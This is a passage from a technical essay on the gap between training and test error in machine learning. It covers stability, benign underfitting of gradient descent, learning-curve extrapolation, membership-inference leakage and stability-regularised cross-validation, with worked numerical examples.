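Models with 50 and 300 features respond to noise about equally, but either can predict better. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on 50 of the 300 features. Least squares on those 50 has a risk of $2.02\sigma^2$. Ridgeless regression on all 300 has a risk of $1.50\sigma^2$ plus its squared bias, which is two thirds of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. If that squared length is $0.3\sigma^2$, the total is $1.7\sigma^2$ and the larger model predicts better. If it is $3\sigma^2$, the total is $3.5\sigma^2$ and the larger model predicts much worse.

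### Trees, neighbours and what a model misses

Patil and colleagues ran a similar experiment with decision trees on 2,000 simulated examples with 50 features. They added leaves to a single tree until its training error reached zero, then averaged increasing numbers of such trees. Test error fell at first, rose as the single tree approached zero training error, and fell again as they added trees. Classical degrees of freedom stayed constant while they added trees, but both random-input versions fell.

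Averaging trees made the algorithm less responsive to noise and also improved its predictions on real labels. The fall in the intrinsic version is evidence for premise 2 because it comes from separate training on pure noise. The fall in the emergent version adds no separate evidence, because these models fit their training data exactly, so their gap equals their test error.

The result changed when Patil and colleagues compared different kinds of model. They tuned ridge regression, $k$-nearest neighbours and random forests for the lowest test error, using 200 examples and 100 features. On data from a linear model, ridge regression predicted best but had far more emergent degrees of freedom than $k$-nearest neighbours. On data that suited forests, the forest predicted best and had far more emergent degrees of freedom than either of the others. This measure rises with the gap when the sample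 size and noise are fixed, so the best predictor in each case had a larger gap than a worse one.

The nearest-neighbour method probably has a small gap here for a reason similar to the constant predictor's. With 100 features, even the closest examples are far away, so a well-tuned version has to average many of them. Its predictions therefore depend little on any single label, but they also miss much of the pattern.

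The ranking of models can change with the amount of data. When Patil and colleagues increased the sample from 100 to 1,000 examples, ridge regression eventually had the lowest error and fewer degrees of freedom than nearest neighbours on the linear data. Forests never had both on the data that suited them.

A gap can also be large because a model is too simple. If the true mean has a part that least squares cannot represent, that part acts like extra noise. In large samples with fewer features than examples, it multiplies the gap by $1 + \sigma_{\text{NL}}^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma_{\text{NL}}^2$ is the variance of the missing part and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the gap doubles, even though each label's weight in its own fitted value is unchanged.

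The lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, shows a related effect. Patil and colleagues simulated 200 examples with 30 features, only 10 of which mattered. When the lasso kept too few features, its emergent degrees of freedom were well above its intrinsic ones. The difference disappeared once the lasso kept enough features to include nearly all 10 that mattered. A developer who read the larger gap as a sign of excess complexity might have removed features when the model needed more.

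### Stability of interpolating learners

When labels are noisy, the swapping identity limits how far stability can explain why some interpolating models predict well. The expected gap of an interpolating model is at least $\sigma^2$, so its average stability is also at least $\sigma^2$, however good its predictions are. When a new example enters the sample, the model reproduces its label, including the noise.

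*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) examines how such changes build up during training. Like Hardt, Recht and Singer, Katende compares two runs whose samples differ in one example, but tracks the difference between their predictions instead of their weights. At each step $t$, the existing difference is multiplied by at most $a_t$, and the step adds at most $b_t$. Combining these bounds over all steps gives a limit on the final difference, which Katende calls a stability certificate. If $a_t$ stays below 1, early differences fade. A small certificate guarantees a small expected gap.

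Katende also argues that some interpolating models predict well although no small certificate exists for them, such as linear regression that picks the shortest coefficient vector fitting the data exactly. Replacing one training example can shift this solution along directions in which inputs hardly vary. The shift has almost no effect on the average error, but it can change some individual predictions considerably. The certificate covers the worst possible replacement. Katende only sketches the proof. In Katende's experiments, growth of the certificate predicted differences in generalisation between optimisers and step sizes, but Katende cautions that a correlation with test error is not guaranteed.

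### Training error above the risk

A learner can do far worse on its training data than on new data and still be close to the best possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an extreme case. A learner sees a sample of numbers between 0 and 1 and has to name a finite set that will not contain new numbers. The loss is 1 if a number is in the set and 0 otherwise, so the empty set is always a perfect answer. If a number occurs twice in the sample, this learner returns the empty set. Otherwise, it returns the set of training numbers.

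If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, the training error is 100%. A new number matches an old one with probability zero, so the risk is 0 and the gap is −100 points. (The rule about repeated numbers makes the learner work for discrete distributions as well.)

That learner is impractical, but Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a standard algorithm in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once (one-pass training). An example has no influence on the weights before it is used, so it is equivalent to a new example, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk. For convex losses and steps of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, this is enough to bring the risk within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest possible, and the proof does not depend on the final model's training error.

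Koren and colleagues construct a convex problem and prove that the risk approaches its lowest possible value at this rate, while the expected training error exceeds the risk by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. They call this *benign underfitting*.

In their construction, each example is a very long list of yes-or-no features, each true with probability $1/(4n^2)$. The model has one weight for each feature. Its main loss on an example is the length of the vector of weights for the features that are true of that example. Training starts with all weights at zero, so this loss starts at zero on every example.

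Another term in the loss has a tiny value but a steep slope, and it pushes the weights away from zero. Extra coordinates of the model record which features the examples so far have had. At each step, the term's gradient lowers the weight of a feature that every earlier example had. Because features are rare, the current example and all later ones very likely lack it, so no later step corrects the weight.

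With four examples and a step size of ½, training might go as follows. The first step lowers the weight of feature A, which is true of none of the four examples. The second lowers B, which is true of example 1 only. The third lowers C, true of examples 1 and 2, and the fourth lowers D, true of examples 1, 2 and 3. All four weights end at −½, which gives these losses if one ignores the tiny steering term:

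| Example | Features with a nonzero weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.87 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.71 |
| 3 | D | 0.50 |
| 4 | none | 0 |
| New example | usually none | 0.03 on average |

The training loss averages 0.52, while the risk is 0.03. With 100 examples and a step size of 0.1, the same calculation gives a training loss of about 0.66 and a risk below 0.01. Koren and colleagues show that at least half of all samples produce this pattern.

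The construction needs an enormous number of features, because at least one has to be true of all the early examples and false for all the later ones. The proof requires at least $n^{4n}$ features for $n$ examples, which is about 4 billion for four examples and $10^{800}$ for a hundred. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) later removed this requirement, obtaining a similar result with on the order of $n^2$ dimensions. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) reduces this to order $n \log n$. That is near the minimum, because with far fewer dimensions than examples, training error would be close to risk for all models at once.

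The loss also has to be non-smooth. For smooth convex losses, the stability bound of Hardt, Recht and Singer gives a γ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for one pass with step size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap must shrink as $n$ grows. With the kinks in this loss, average stability is as bad as the worst-case bounds allow.

Convexity determines the direction of the gap. Koren and colleagues show that, with steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the risk exceeds the training error by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on average. This is because the model's risk is close to the lowest possible, and the lowest achievable training error is only that order below the training error of the best fixed model. If the average of the losses is convex but the individual losses are not, the risk can be much larger than the training error and still be close to the lowest possible.

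A small change to the algorithm nearly removes the gap. Gradient descent now draws each example at random from the whole training sample, so some examples come up several times and others never. Koren and colleagues prove that, for a suitable average of the weights over training, the risk is again within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best and the gap is also of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds for every convex problem with a limited slope, including the one they constructed. On that problem, two versions of gradient descent both have close to the lowest possible risk, but one has a large gap and the other has almost none.

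The final weights of the version with the small gap can still be sensitive to the training sample. On another problem, replacing one training example moves them by a distance of order 1 on average, however large the sample.

These worst cases show that good predictions do not always require a small gap, though Koren and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training behaves this way. A selection rule that penalises the absolute gap, such as the one Valdes Gonzalez uses, would penalise the one-pass model for its poor training performance and might reject it in favour of a model with a higher risk.

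### Stability and learnability

In some problems, instability does make learning fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one in which each example switches each coordinate of a weight vector on or off by a separate fair coin flip. The loss is the length of the vector over the coordinates that are on, so the zero vector is best. With 10 examples, a given coordinate is off in all of them with probability 1/1,024. If there are 5,000 coordinates, at least one is almost certainly off in all 10 examples. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has zero training error and a risk of ½.

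The zero vector also has zero training error here, so an algorithm that minimises training error might still pick it. By adding a small term to the loss and allowing infinitely many coordinates, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ensure that the only minimiser has a risk of at least ½, however large the sample, even though the lowest possible risk is at most 0.01. A penalty on the squared length of the vector, as in ridge regression, makes the algorithm stable. If the penalty shrinks at the right rate as the sample grows, the risk approaches the lowest possible for every distribution. The more stable algorithm predicts better here, as premise 2 suggests.

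They then prove, in general, that a problem is learnable exactly when some algorithm is both stable and has a training error that approaches the lowest training error in the class as the sample grows. Learnable here means that some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk in the class at the same rate for every distribution.

It is easy to see why these properties are sufficient. Let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest risk in the class. It does not depend on the sample, so its expected training error equals its risk, and therefore

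$$\mathbb{E}[R(A(S))] - R(h^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat R_S(A(S))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_S(A(S)) - \hat R_S(h^*)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the expected gap, which stability keeps small. The second is at most the difference between the algorithm's training error and the lowest training error in the class. For the constant predictor, the gap is zero and the second term is large. For one-pass gradient descent on 100 of Koren and colleagues' examples, the terms are roughly −0.66 and +0.66 in a typical bad sample, so they almost cancel.

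Such cancellation cannot persist in ordinary classification. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a class of classifiers is learnable, any algorithm that chooses from it and approaches the lowest risk under every distribution must also have a gap that shrinks to zero. This result holds only in the limit of large samples and for classes that are learnable without assumptions about the data, so it has little bearing on a network that can fit random labels at the sample size in use.

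The proof of the converse shows why the theorem does not rank two given learners. It turns any successful algorithm into a stable one by training it on only $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ examples. Replacing an unused example does not change the output, so the new algorithm is stable on average over the examples. Its training error is close to its risk because it does not use most of the sample. Its risk still approaches the lowest possible, since $\sqrt{n}$ also grows without limit.

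Suppose an algorithm has a risk of 10% plus $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a training error of 10% minus $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Trained on all 10,000 | Trained on 100 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Training error on all 10,000 | 9% | 19.8% |
| Risk | 11% | 20% |
| Gap | 2 points | 0.2 points |

Ignoring 99% of the data cuts the gap to a tenth of its size but nearly doubles the error. Both versions satisfy the theorem because both approach a risk of 10% as the sample grows. However, the stable version needs 100 million examples to reach the 11% risk that the original reaches with 10,000.

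## What a smaller gap says when held-out error is equal

Premise 3 concerns two models that predict equally well, so there is no trade-off between a small gap and a low held-out error. Models A and B both have a held-out error of 10%, and their gaps differ by 7 points only because A's training error is 1% and B's is 8%. Saying that B has a smaller gap is therefore the same as saying that it fits its training data less well, and few people would choose B if it were described the second way.

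For accuracy on new cases from the same distribution, this fact adds nothing to a precise held-out error, which already includes any harm from fitting the sample too closely or too loosely. If a clinic tries both models on its next 1,000 patients without retraining them, it should expect about 100 mistakes from each. (How close two measured errors must be to count as equal is a separate question of measurement.)

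A even does better than B if some training cases reappear in use. Suppose a fifth of the photographs submitted to a classifier were in its training sample, correctly labelled. A then misclassifies 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% of all submissions, and B misclassifies 9.6%. The benefit is smaller if the training labels are noisy, because A may have learned the wrong labels.

### Small held-out samples

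With only 154 held-out women, two models can have equal held-out error by chance, and training error might then help to separate them. As with Stein's formula, adding an estimate of the expected gap to the training error gives a second estimate of the risk. For neural networks, the criterion in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1992) adds to the training loss a measure of the network's complexity divided by the number of examples, which is the expected gap in large samples.

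This second estimate doesn't automatically favour the model with the smaller gap. If the theoretical expected gap is 4 points for both A and B, the estimated risks are 5% for A and 12% for B, which favours A. If it is 9 points for A and 2 for B, both estimates are 10% and the models remain tied. The estimate favours B only if A's expected gap exceeds B's by more than the measured difference of 7 points.

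Murata and colleagues also warn that their criterion only works when one network contains the other as a special case. Training loss varies by chance from sample to sample. With 10,000 examples and a complexity of 100, the correction for the gap is 0.01, while the chance variation is about 0.01 times the standard deviation of a single example's loss. This variation is nearly the same for two nested networks, so it cancels when they are compared, but for two different architectures it generally doesn't cancel and can be much larger than the correction.

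### When the amount of data changes

A hospital with 600 records this year may have 1,200 next year and retrain its models. Two models with equal held-out error at 600 records may not have equal error at 1,200, and the gap can add information about how they will compare after retraining.

Linear regression with shrinkage shows how. Suppose the features are uncorrelated in the sample and scaled so that each has a mean square of 1. Least squares then estimates each coefficient $\theta$ with variance $v = \sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The learner multiplies every estimate by a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Its error on one coefficient is

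$$c\hat\theta - \theta = -(1-c)\theta + c(\hat\theta - \theta).$$

The first part is bias and the second is noise that averages zero. Squaring and averaging gives the amount that this coefficient adds to the prediction error, beyond the noise that no model can remove:

$$\text{excess error} = (1-c)^2\theta^2 + c^2 v.$$

Each coefficient also adds $c$ to the degrees of freedom, and so adds $2cv$ to the expected gap at fixed inputs.

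Now set $\theta^2 = v = 1$ and compare $c = 0.3$ with $c = 0.7$. The heavier shrinkage has a squared bias of 0.49 and a variance of 0.09. The lighter shrinkage has the same two numbers the other way round. Both have an excess error of 0.58, but their gaps are 0.6 and 1.4. Changing the sample size changes $v$ and breaks the tie:

| Training sample | v | Excess error, c = 0.3 | Excess error, c = 0.7 | Lowest possible for any c |
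|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.667 |
| Original | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.500 |
| Double | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.335 | 0.333 |

With twice the data, the learner with the larger gap has clearly lower held-out error, but with half the data, the learner with the smaller gap does better. More data reduces variance but doesn't change the bias of a fixed $c$, so the learner whose error is mostly variance improves more. As the sample grows without limit, the excess error approaches 0.09 for the learner with the larger gap and 0.49 for the other.

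The last column shows that each learner suits a different sample size. The best $c$ is $\theta^2/(\theta^2 + v)$, which is one third for the half sample and two thirds for the double sample. In effect, one of the tied learners is tuned for less data than the hospital has, and the other for more.

A developer who retunes $c$ whenever new data arrive gets the error in the last column in either case, and the old gaps no longer matter. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty adjusts partly without retuning, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients less as examples accumulate. If the two learners are ridge regressions with fixed penalties that start at $c = 0.3$ and $c = 0.7$, doubling the data gives excess errors of 0.40 and 0.37, and halving it gives 0.74 and 0.79. The order is the same as in the table, but the differences are much smaller.

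The inference also fails if the gap doesn't come from variance at new inputs. If A is a fixed rule with a table of stored labels, doubling the data makes the table longer but doesn't change A's predictions for new patients.

### Extrapolating from training and held-out error

Researchers worked out a more general version of this reasoning in the early 1990s. A *learning curve* shows how error changes with the number of training examples. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If $H_0$ is the average loss of the true distribution itself, then for large samples

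$$\text{test loss} \approx H_0 + \frac{m}{2n}, \qquad \text{training loss} \approx H_0 - \frac{m}{2n},$$

where $m$ measures the model's complexity. When the true distribution is in the model, $m$ is the number of adjustable parameters. With 50 parameters and 1,000 examples, the test loss is 0.025 above $H_0$ and the training loss 0.025 below it. Least squares at fixed inputs has the same symmetry, with expected errors of $\sigma^2(1 + d/n)$ and $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$.

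If the two curves approach their common limit symmetrically, the limit is halfway between them, at the test error minus half the gap. So when two models have the same test error, the one with the larger gap has the lower limit. The midpoint is 5.5% for A and 9% for B.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, turned this idea into a method for deciding which classifiers are worth a long training run, because the best classifier on a small sample may not be the best on the full database. They modelled test error as $a + b/n^\alpha$ and training error as $a - b/n^\alpha$. The sum is constant at $2a$, and the difference is a straight line when plotted against $n$ on logarithmic scales. A developer trains on several samples of moderate size, fits both lines, and extends the curves to larger samples.

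They tested the model on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, LeNet (an early image-recognition network) and a modified LeNet with more feature maps. After training on 12,000 digits, it was already obvious that the new network would do better on the full 60,000, but they wanted to know how much better before committing to a three-week run. From three points on the new network's curves, they predicted a test error less than half of LeNet's. The full run agreed well with the prediction.

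According to the statistical-mechanics calculations that Cortes and colleagues cite, the exponent $\alpha$ lies between ½ and 1. Applied to A and B, the symmetric model gives these test errors at the two ends of that range:

| Training sample | A, α = 1 | B, α = 1 | A, α = ½ | B, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 14.5% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Current | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Double | 7.8% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

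As with shrinkage, a developer who expects more data would choose A, and one who has to retrain on less would choose B. The exponent affects only the size of the difference here, but it could change the order if it differed between A and B. Cortes and colleagues found smaller exponents, and so slower learning, on harder tasks. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, 1992) shows that the form of the curve depends on whether the labels are noisy and whether the model is deterministic. Error can fall as $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$, or approach a non-zero limit at rate $1/n$.

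The symmetry itself needs what statisticians call regular conditions. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, set them out for models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true distribution, the examples must be independent draws, and there must be many more examples than parameters. The Fisher information matrix must also have full rank, which roughly means that every small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. (The earlier result of Murata and colleagues doesn't need the true distribution to be in the model. The limit is then the loss of the best available model.)

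Neural networks can break the rank condition. If a hidden unit has an output weight of zero, its input weights have no effect on the prediction, so the data can't determine them. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, analyse Bayesian learning in a simple model of this kind. With five input weights, the test loss is about $5/(2n)$ above its limit when the true output weight is far from zero, but only $1/(2n)$ above when it is zero. Training loss doesn't change to match, so the symmetry fails near such points. They conclude that the usual methods can't estimate test error from training error there.

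The midpoint of training and held-out error is more obviously a poor estimate of the error with more data when a model interpolates. Suppose a clear rule determines the right label, but 10% of recorded labels are wrong at random. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier errs when either the new case's label or its neighbour's is wrong, but not both. In large samples its error is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Its training error is always zero, so the midpoint is 9%, but more data will never reduce the held-out error to 9%.

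All of these cases fit one formula with an adjustable share $s$:

$$\text{limit} = \text{test error} - s \times \text{gap}.$$

The symmetric theory has $s = 1/2$. A fixed rule with a table has $s = 0$, and the regression with fixed shrinkage has $s = c/2$. With $c = 0.7$, the symmetric theory would predict a limit below the noise level, which is impossible, whereas $s = 0.35$ gives the correct limit of 0.09. If $s$ were 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, their limits would be 9.1% and 8.2%, and B would eventually have the lower held-out error despite its smaller gap. One pair of errors isn't enough to determine $s$. Training both algorithms on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the data gives a much better estimate, and the held-out errors at those sizes show most of what a developer wants to know.

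### When the population changes

Valdes Gonzalez penalised large gaps partly to encourage steady behaviour when the data shift. The shrinkage example can test that hope with two features instead of one. Let the first have $\theta^2 = 2$ and the second $\theta^2 = 0$, so that only the first matters, and keep $v = 1$. The learners still tie, with an average excess error of 0.58 per feature and the same gaps as before:

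| | c = 0.3 (smaller gap) | c = 0.7 (larger gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess error from the useful feature | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| Excess error from the useless feature | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average if the useful feature's variance doubles | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Average if the useless feature's variance doubles | 0.63 | 0.83 |

At a new hospital, the learner with the larger gap does better if patients vary more in the measurement that predicts the disease, and the learner with the smaller gap does better if they vary more in an irrelevant measurement. The training and held-out errors from the first hospital are the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the gap alone which learner will do better after a shift.

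### What the gap reveals about membership

A and B differ in average self-influence, which is the expected gap, even though their held-out accuracy is the same. Self-influence can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This *membership* can be sensitive in itself, for example if everyone in the training sample had a certain illness.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines a measure of this leakage. An observer is given, with equal probability, either a record from the training sample or a fresh one from the same population. The observer can query the model and then guesses which kind of record it is. The *membership advantage* is the rate at which the observer says "member" for training records minus the rate for fresh ones. It is 0 if the observer guesses blindly and 1 if the observer is always right.

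Suppose the observer guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. For A, this happens with 99% of training records and 90% of fresh ones, so the advantage is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. For B it is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. In general,

$$\text{advantage} = \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy} = \text{gap}.$$

An advantage of 0.09 means guessing right 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, so neither model reveals much about a typical person in this way. But A reveals more than B, so B has a real benefit here, which supports premise 3.

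Yeom and colleagues prove the same relation for any bounded loss, with the gap divided by the largest possible loss. For regression with normally distributed errors, their observer's advantage depends on the ratio of test error to training error. The mean of ten scores has an expected test error of 110 and an expected training error of 90, which gives an advantage of about 0.05. Errors of 1,010 and 990 have the same gap of 20 but give an advantage of only about 0.005. When test errors are equal, however, a smaller gap always means a smaller advantage in this calculation.

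These results give a lower bound on leakage, and a better-informed observer may infer membership much more accurately than the bound implies. Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. Under fairly mild assumptions, someone can alter a stable training algorithm so that its gap hardly changes, yet anyone who shares a secret key with it can identify the training examples almost perfectly. They also trained image networks in a similar way and found that membership leaked with very little loss of accuracy. So B's 2-point gap doesn't prove that B is private.

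Differential privacy does put an upper limit on the advantage. It requires that replacing one record multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$, and Yeom and colleagues show that every observer's advantage is then at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$, which is about 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

### Measured leakage in image classifiers

In practice the gap and leakage often rise together, but the reasons matter when comparing two particular models. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers of different designs and sizes and measured how accurately several established tests could tell training images from new ones. In a small experiment with two network designs, a larger gap went with more accurate detection overall, but with less accurate detection within each design.

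This can happen if the design and size of a network affect both the gap and the leakage. For that reason, Baluta and colleagues treat both the reversal and the overall trend as misleading. One detection test had an accuracy of 50% at the smallest observed gap and 97% at the largest, an apparent effect of 47 points. After they adjusted for the number of parameters, the estimated effect was 30 points for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and zero for networks trained with squared error.

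The individual figures from their study show how loosely the gap fixes the amount of leakage:

| Parameters | Accuracy gap | Detection accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84,542 | 10.4 points | 56.4% | 0.13 |
| 203,264 | 10.2 points | 63.3% | 0.27 |
| 9,835,146 | 10.9 points | 56.7% | 0.13 |

The three networks have nearly the same gap, but one leaks about twice as much as the other two. All three advantages are above the minimum set by the gap because the detection test uses the model's full set of output probabilities, not just whether its answer is right.

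The causal estimates depend heavily on assumptions. For another detection test, Baluta and colleagues estimate the effect of the gap at 0.12 or 0.68, depending on whether they assume that the distance between the model's average outputs on training and new images separately affects detection. They also trained their networks on only 1,000 or 5,000 images each. The study is better evidence against a single rule linking the gap to leakage than for any particular effect size.

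### Measured leakage in language models

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to measuring the expected gap directly in a language model. They reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They then compared the retrained model with the official one, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents.

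In the main group of 4,832 pairs, each inserted document appeared once. Including a document lowered its average log loss by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, so the model gave each token about 2% more probability on average. Because the coin flip made the two groups comparable, this difference estimates the gap between training and held-out documents of this kind.

The effect was similar across document types, ranging from 0.0178 to 0.0264, but leakage differed. A common measure of leakage is the AUC, the probability that a detection test scores a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen new one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.718 for scientific papers and 0.962 for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

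The reason is that detection depends on how much scores vary between documents, as well as on the average difference. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. The average difference of 0.0221 and the spread that Banaei and colleagues report then imply an AUC of about 0.76, close to the 0.767 they measured over all types. Halving the spread would raise it to about 0.92 without changing the gap at all. (Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, which may have made their scores more variable.)

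Within one type of document, leakage did grow with the gap. The effect rose from 0.023 for a paper that appeared once to 0.726 for one that appeared 32 times, almost in proportion to the number of appearances. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new papers caught 6% of those seen once and 79% of those seen eight times, though the 79% figure comes from only about 100 pairs. All these figures come from one model at one stage of training, and measuring them required a near-identical comparison model that no outsider would have.

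The experiment also shows learning that the gap does not measure. The model's predictions on scientific papers that were in neither training set improved by 0.042 per token, more than the extra improvement from including a paper. The model had learned something about scientific papers in general, which lowers training and held-out loss together and so cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

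In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks worked better when a model was trained on the same text repeatedly. They trained thousands of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. With a single pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It didn't rise steadily with model size, and was 0.699 for 85 million parameters but 0.553 for about a billion. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

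Repeated passes usually lower training loss more than held-out loss, so this result is consistent with a link to the gap. But the rise was in an average over all texts. At very low false-alarm rates, where an observer makes only the most confident identifications, the observer sometimes made fewer correct identifications after later passes than after earlier ones.

Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from getting the model to reproduce it, though people often call both "memorisation". In an experiment by Hayes and colleagues, texts that were easy to detect were no easier to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that their test most strongly identified as training data, of which 713 were. Even the easiest of those 713 would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence.

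## Experiments that chose models by stability or by gap

Developers usually try dozens of settings and keep the model with the lowest error on a validation set. If that set is small, the lowest error is partly due to luck, so a second criterion, such as stability or the gap, might improve the choice.

### Why the winner's validation error is too low

Suppose 100 candidate models all have a risk of 20%, and a developer tests them on the same 100 validation examples. Each measured error has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the lowest of the 100 measured errors will be about 11% on average, although the risk of the model with that error is still 20%.

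The choice suffers as well as the estimate. If one of the 100 candidates had a risk of 15%, it would have the lowest validation error outright only about one time in ten. (Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, so both problems are usually milder than this.)

*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) collects cases from earlier work in which a chosen model's validation error was far below its error on new data. Reunanen used leave-one-out testing to choose a nearest-neighbour classifier for sonar signals. The classifier's error was 3% in that test and 25% on new data. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 64 validation examples and got an error of about 4% in validation and about 20% in testing. Rao and colleagues chose among 100,000 classifiers on data with random labels. The chosen classifier's leave-one-out error averaged 16.8%, though no classifier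 can do better than 50% on such data. Cory-Wright and Gómez add that validation does not always underestimate the error.

The standard remedy is *nested cross-validation*, which repeats the whole selection on part of the data and tests the selected model on the rest. This gives a less biased error estimate but doesn't change which model the developer ends up with. Choosing a better model requires a criterion that provides some information about risk beyond the validation error.

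### Adding stability to cross-validation

Cory-Wright and Gómez use stability as that criterion. They start from *k-fold cross-validation*, which divides the sample into $k$ parts, or folds, and trains $k$ models, each leaving out a different fold. The cross-validation error, CV, is the average loss over all examples, with each example's loss measured on the model that did not train on it.

They then compare each of these models with the one trained on the whole sample. With $S_{-j}$ for the sample without fold $j$, their *empirical hypothesis stability* is

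$$\hat\mu = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\ell(A(S_{-j}), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\big|.$$

Retraining without one fold changes the loss on each of the $n$ examples. The measure is the average absolute change for the fold where this average is largest.

This measures stability by retraining and does not use the gap between training and test error. The two are related, since the loss on an example in the removed fold changes from a training loss to a held-out loss. It follows that $\hat\mu$ is at least $1/k$ of the difference between CV and the training error. But $\hat\mu$ also counts changes on all the other examples, and it takes absolute values, so rises and falls cannot cancel. The three contrived learners from the hospital examples show how much this matters, here with five folds:

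| Learner | CV error | Expected gap | Empirical hypothesis stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-sum learner | 10% | 0 | almost always about 0.20 |
| Rule with table | 10% | 10 points | about 0.02 |
| Rule alone | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Removing a fold changes the parity of the coins half the time, and when it does, the loss changes on 20% of patients. With five folds, at least one removal almost always changes the parity. The table scores worst on the gap, but the coin-sum learner scores worst on $\hat\mu$ by a factor of ten. The $\hat\mu$ ranking agrees better with how much the learners' predictions for new patients vary.

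For losses between 0 and 1 and $m$ candidates, Cory-Wright and Gómez prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$\text{risk} \le \mathrm{CV} + q(\hat\mu) + \sqrt{\frac{k\log(2km/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A model's error on the fold left out of its training estimates that model's risk, and the square root allows for chance in the estimate. The developer will use the model trained on the whole sample, however, and its risk differs from that of the first model by at most the average change in loss on new examples. Since $\hat\mu$ measures this change on the sample, the function $q$ raises it to an upper confidence limit for new examples.

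The square-root term is the same for every candidate and $q$ never decreases, so of two candidates with equal CV error, the more stable one has a bound at least as good. The bound is a weak guarantee: with 1,000 examples, five folds, 100 candidates and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 0.16. The function $q$ must also cover every change in loss the algorithm could produce on any training sample, which can make the bound useless for a very flexible algorithm.

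Cory-Wright and Gómez therefore take only the form of their rule from the bound. They choose the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{CV} + \lambda\hat\mu.$$

Suppose one candidate has a CV error of 10.0 and a $\hat\mu$ of 2.0, and another has 10.2 and 1.0. Ordinary cross-validation, with λ = 0, selects the first. With λ = 0.5 the scores are 11.0 and 10.7, so the second is selected.

The procedure also uses the data to choose λ, through an outer round of cross-validation. It sets one fold aside, applies the rule to the remaining data with each value of λ on a list, and tests each resulting model on that fold. After repeating this for every fold, it keeps the λ with the lowest total loss and applies the rule with that λ to the full sample. The list includes zero, so the procedure can return to ordinary cross-validation if the penalty doesn't help.

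### When the penalty helps

The penalty helps only in some cases, which Cory-Wright and Gómez work out for ridge regression with two possible penalties on the coefficients. They assume that the features are independent with equal variance and that the folds are large. Ridge regression then multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a shrinkage factor, $c_1$ for the heavier penalty and $c_2$ for the lighter one.

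Let $r$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, which here is the average squared coefficient divided by the variance of its least-squares estimate. Their threshold simplifies to

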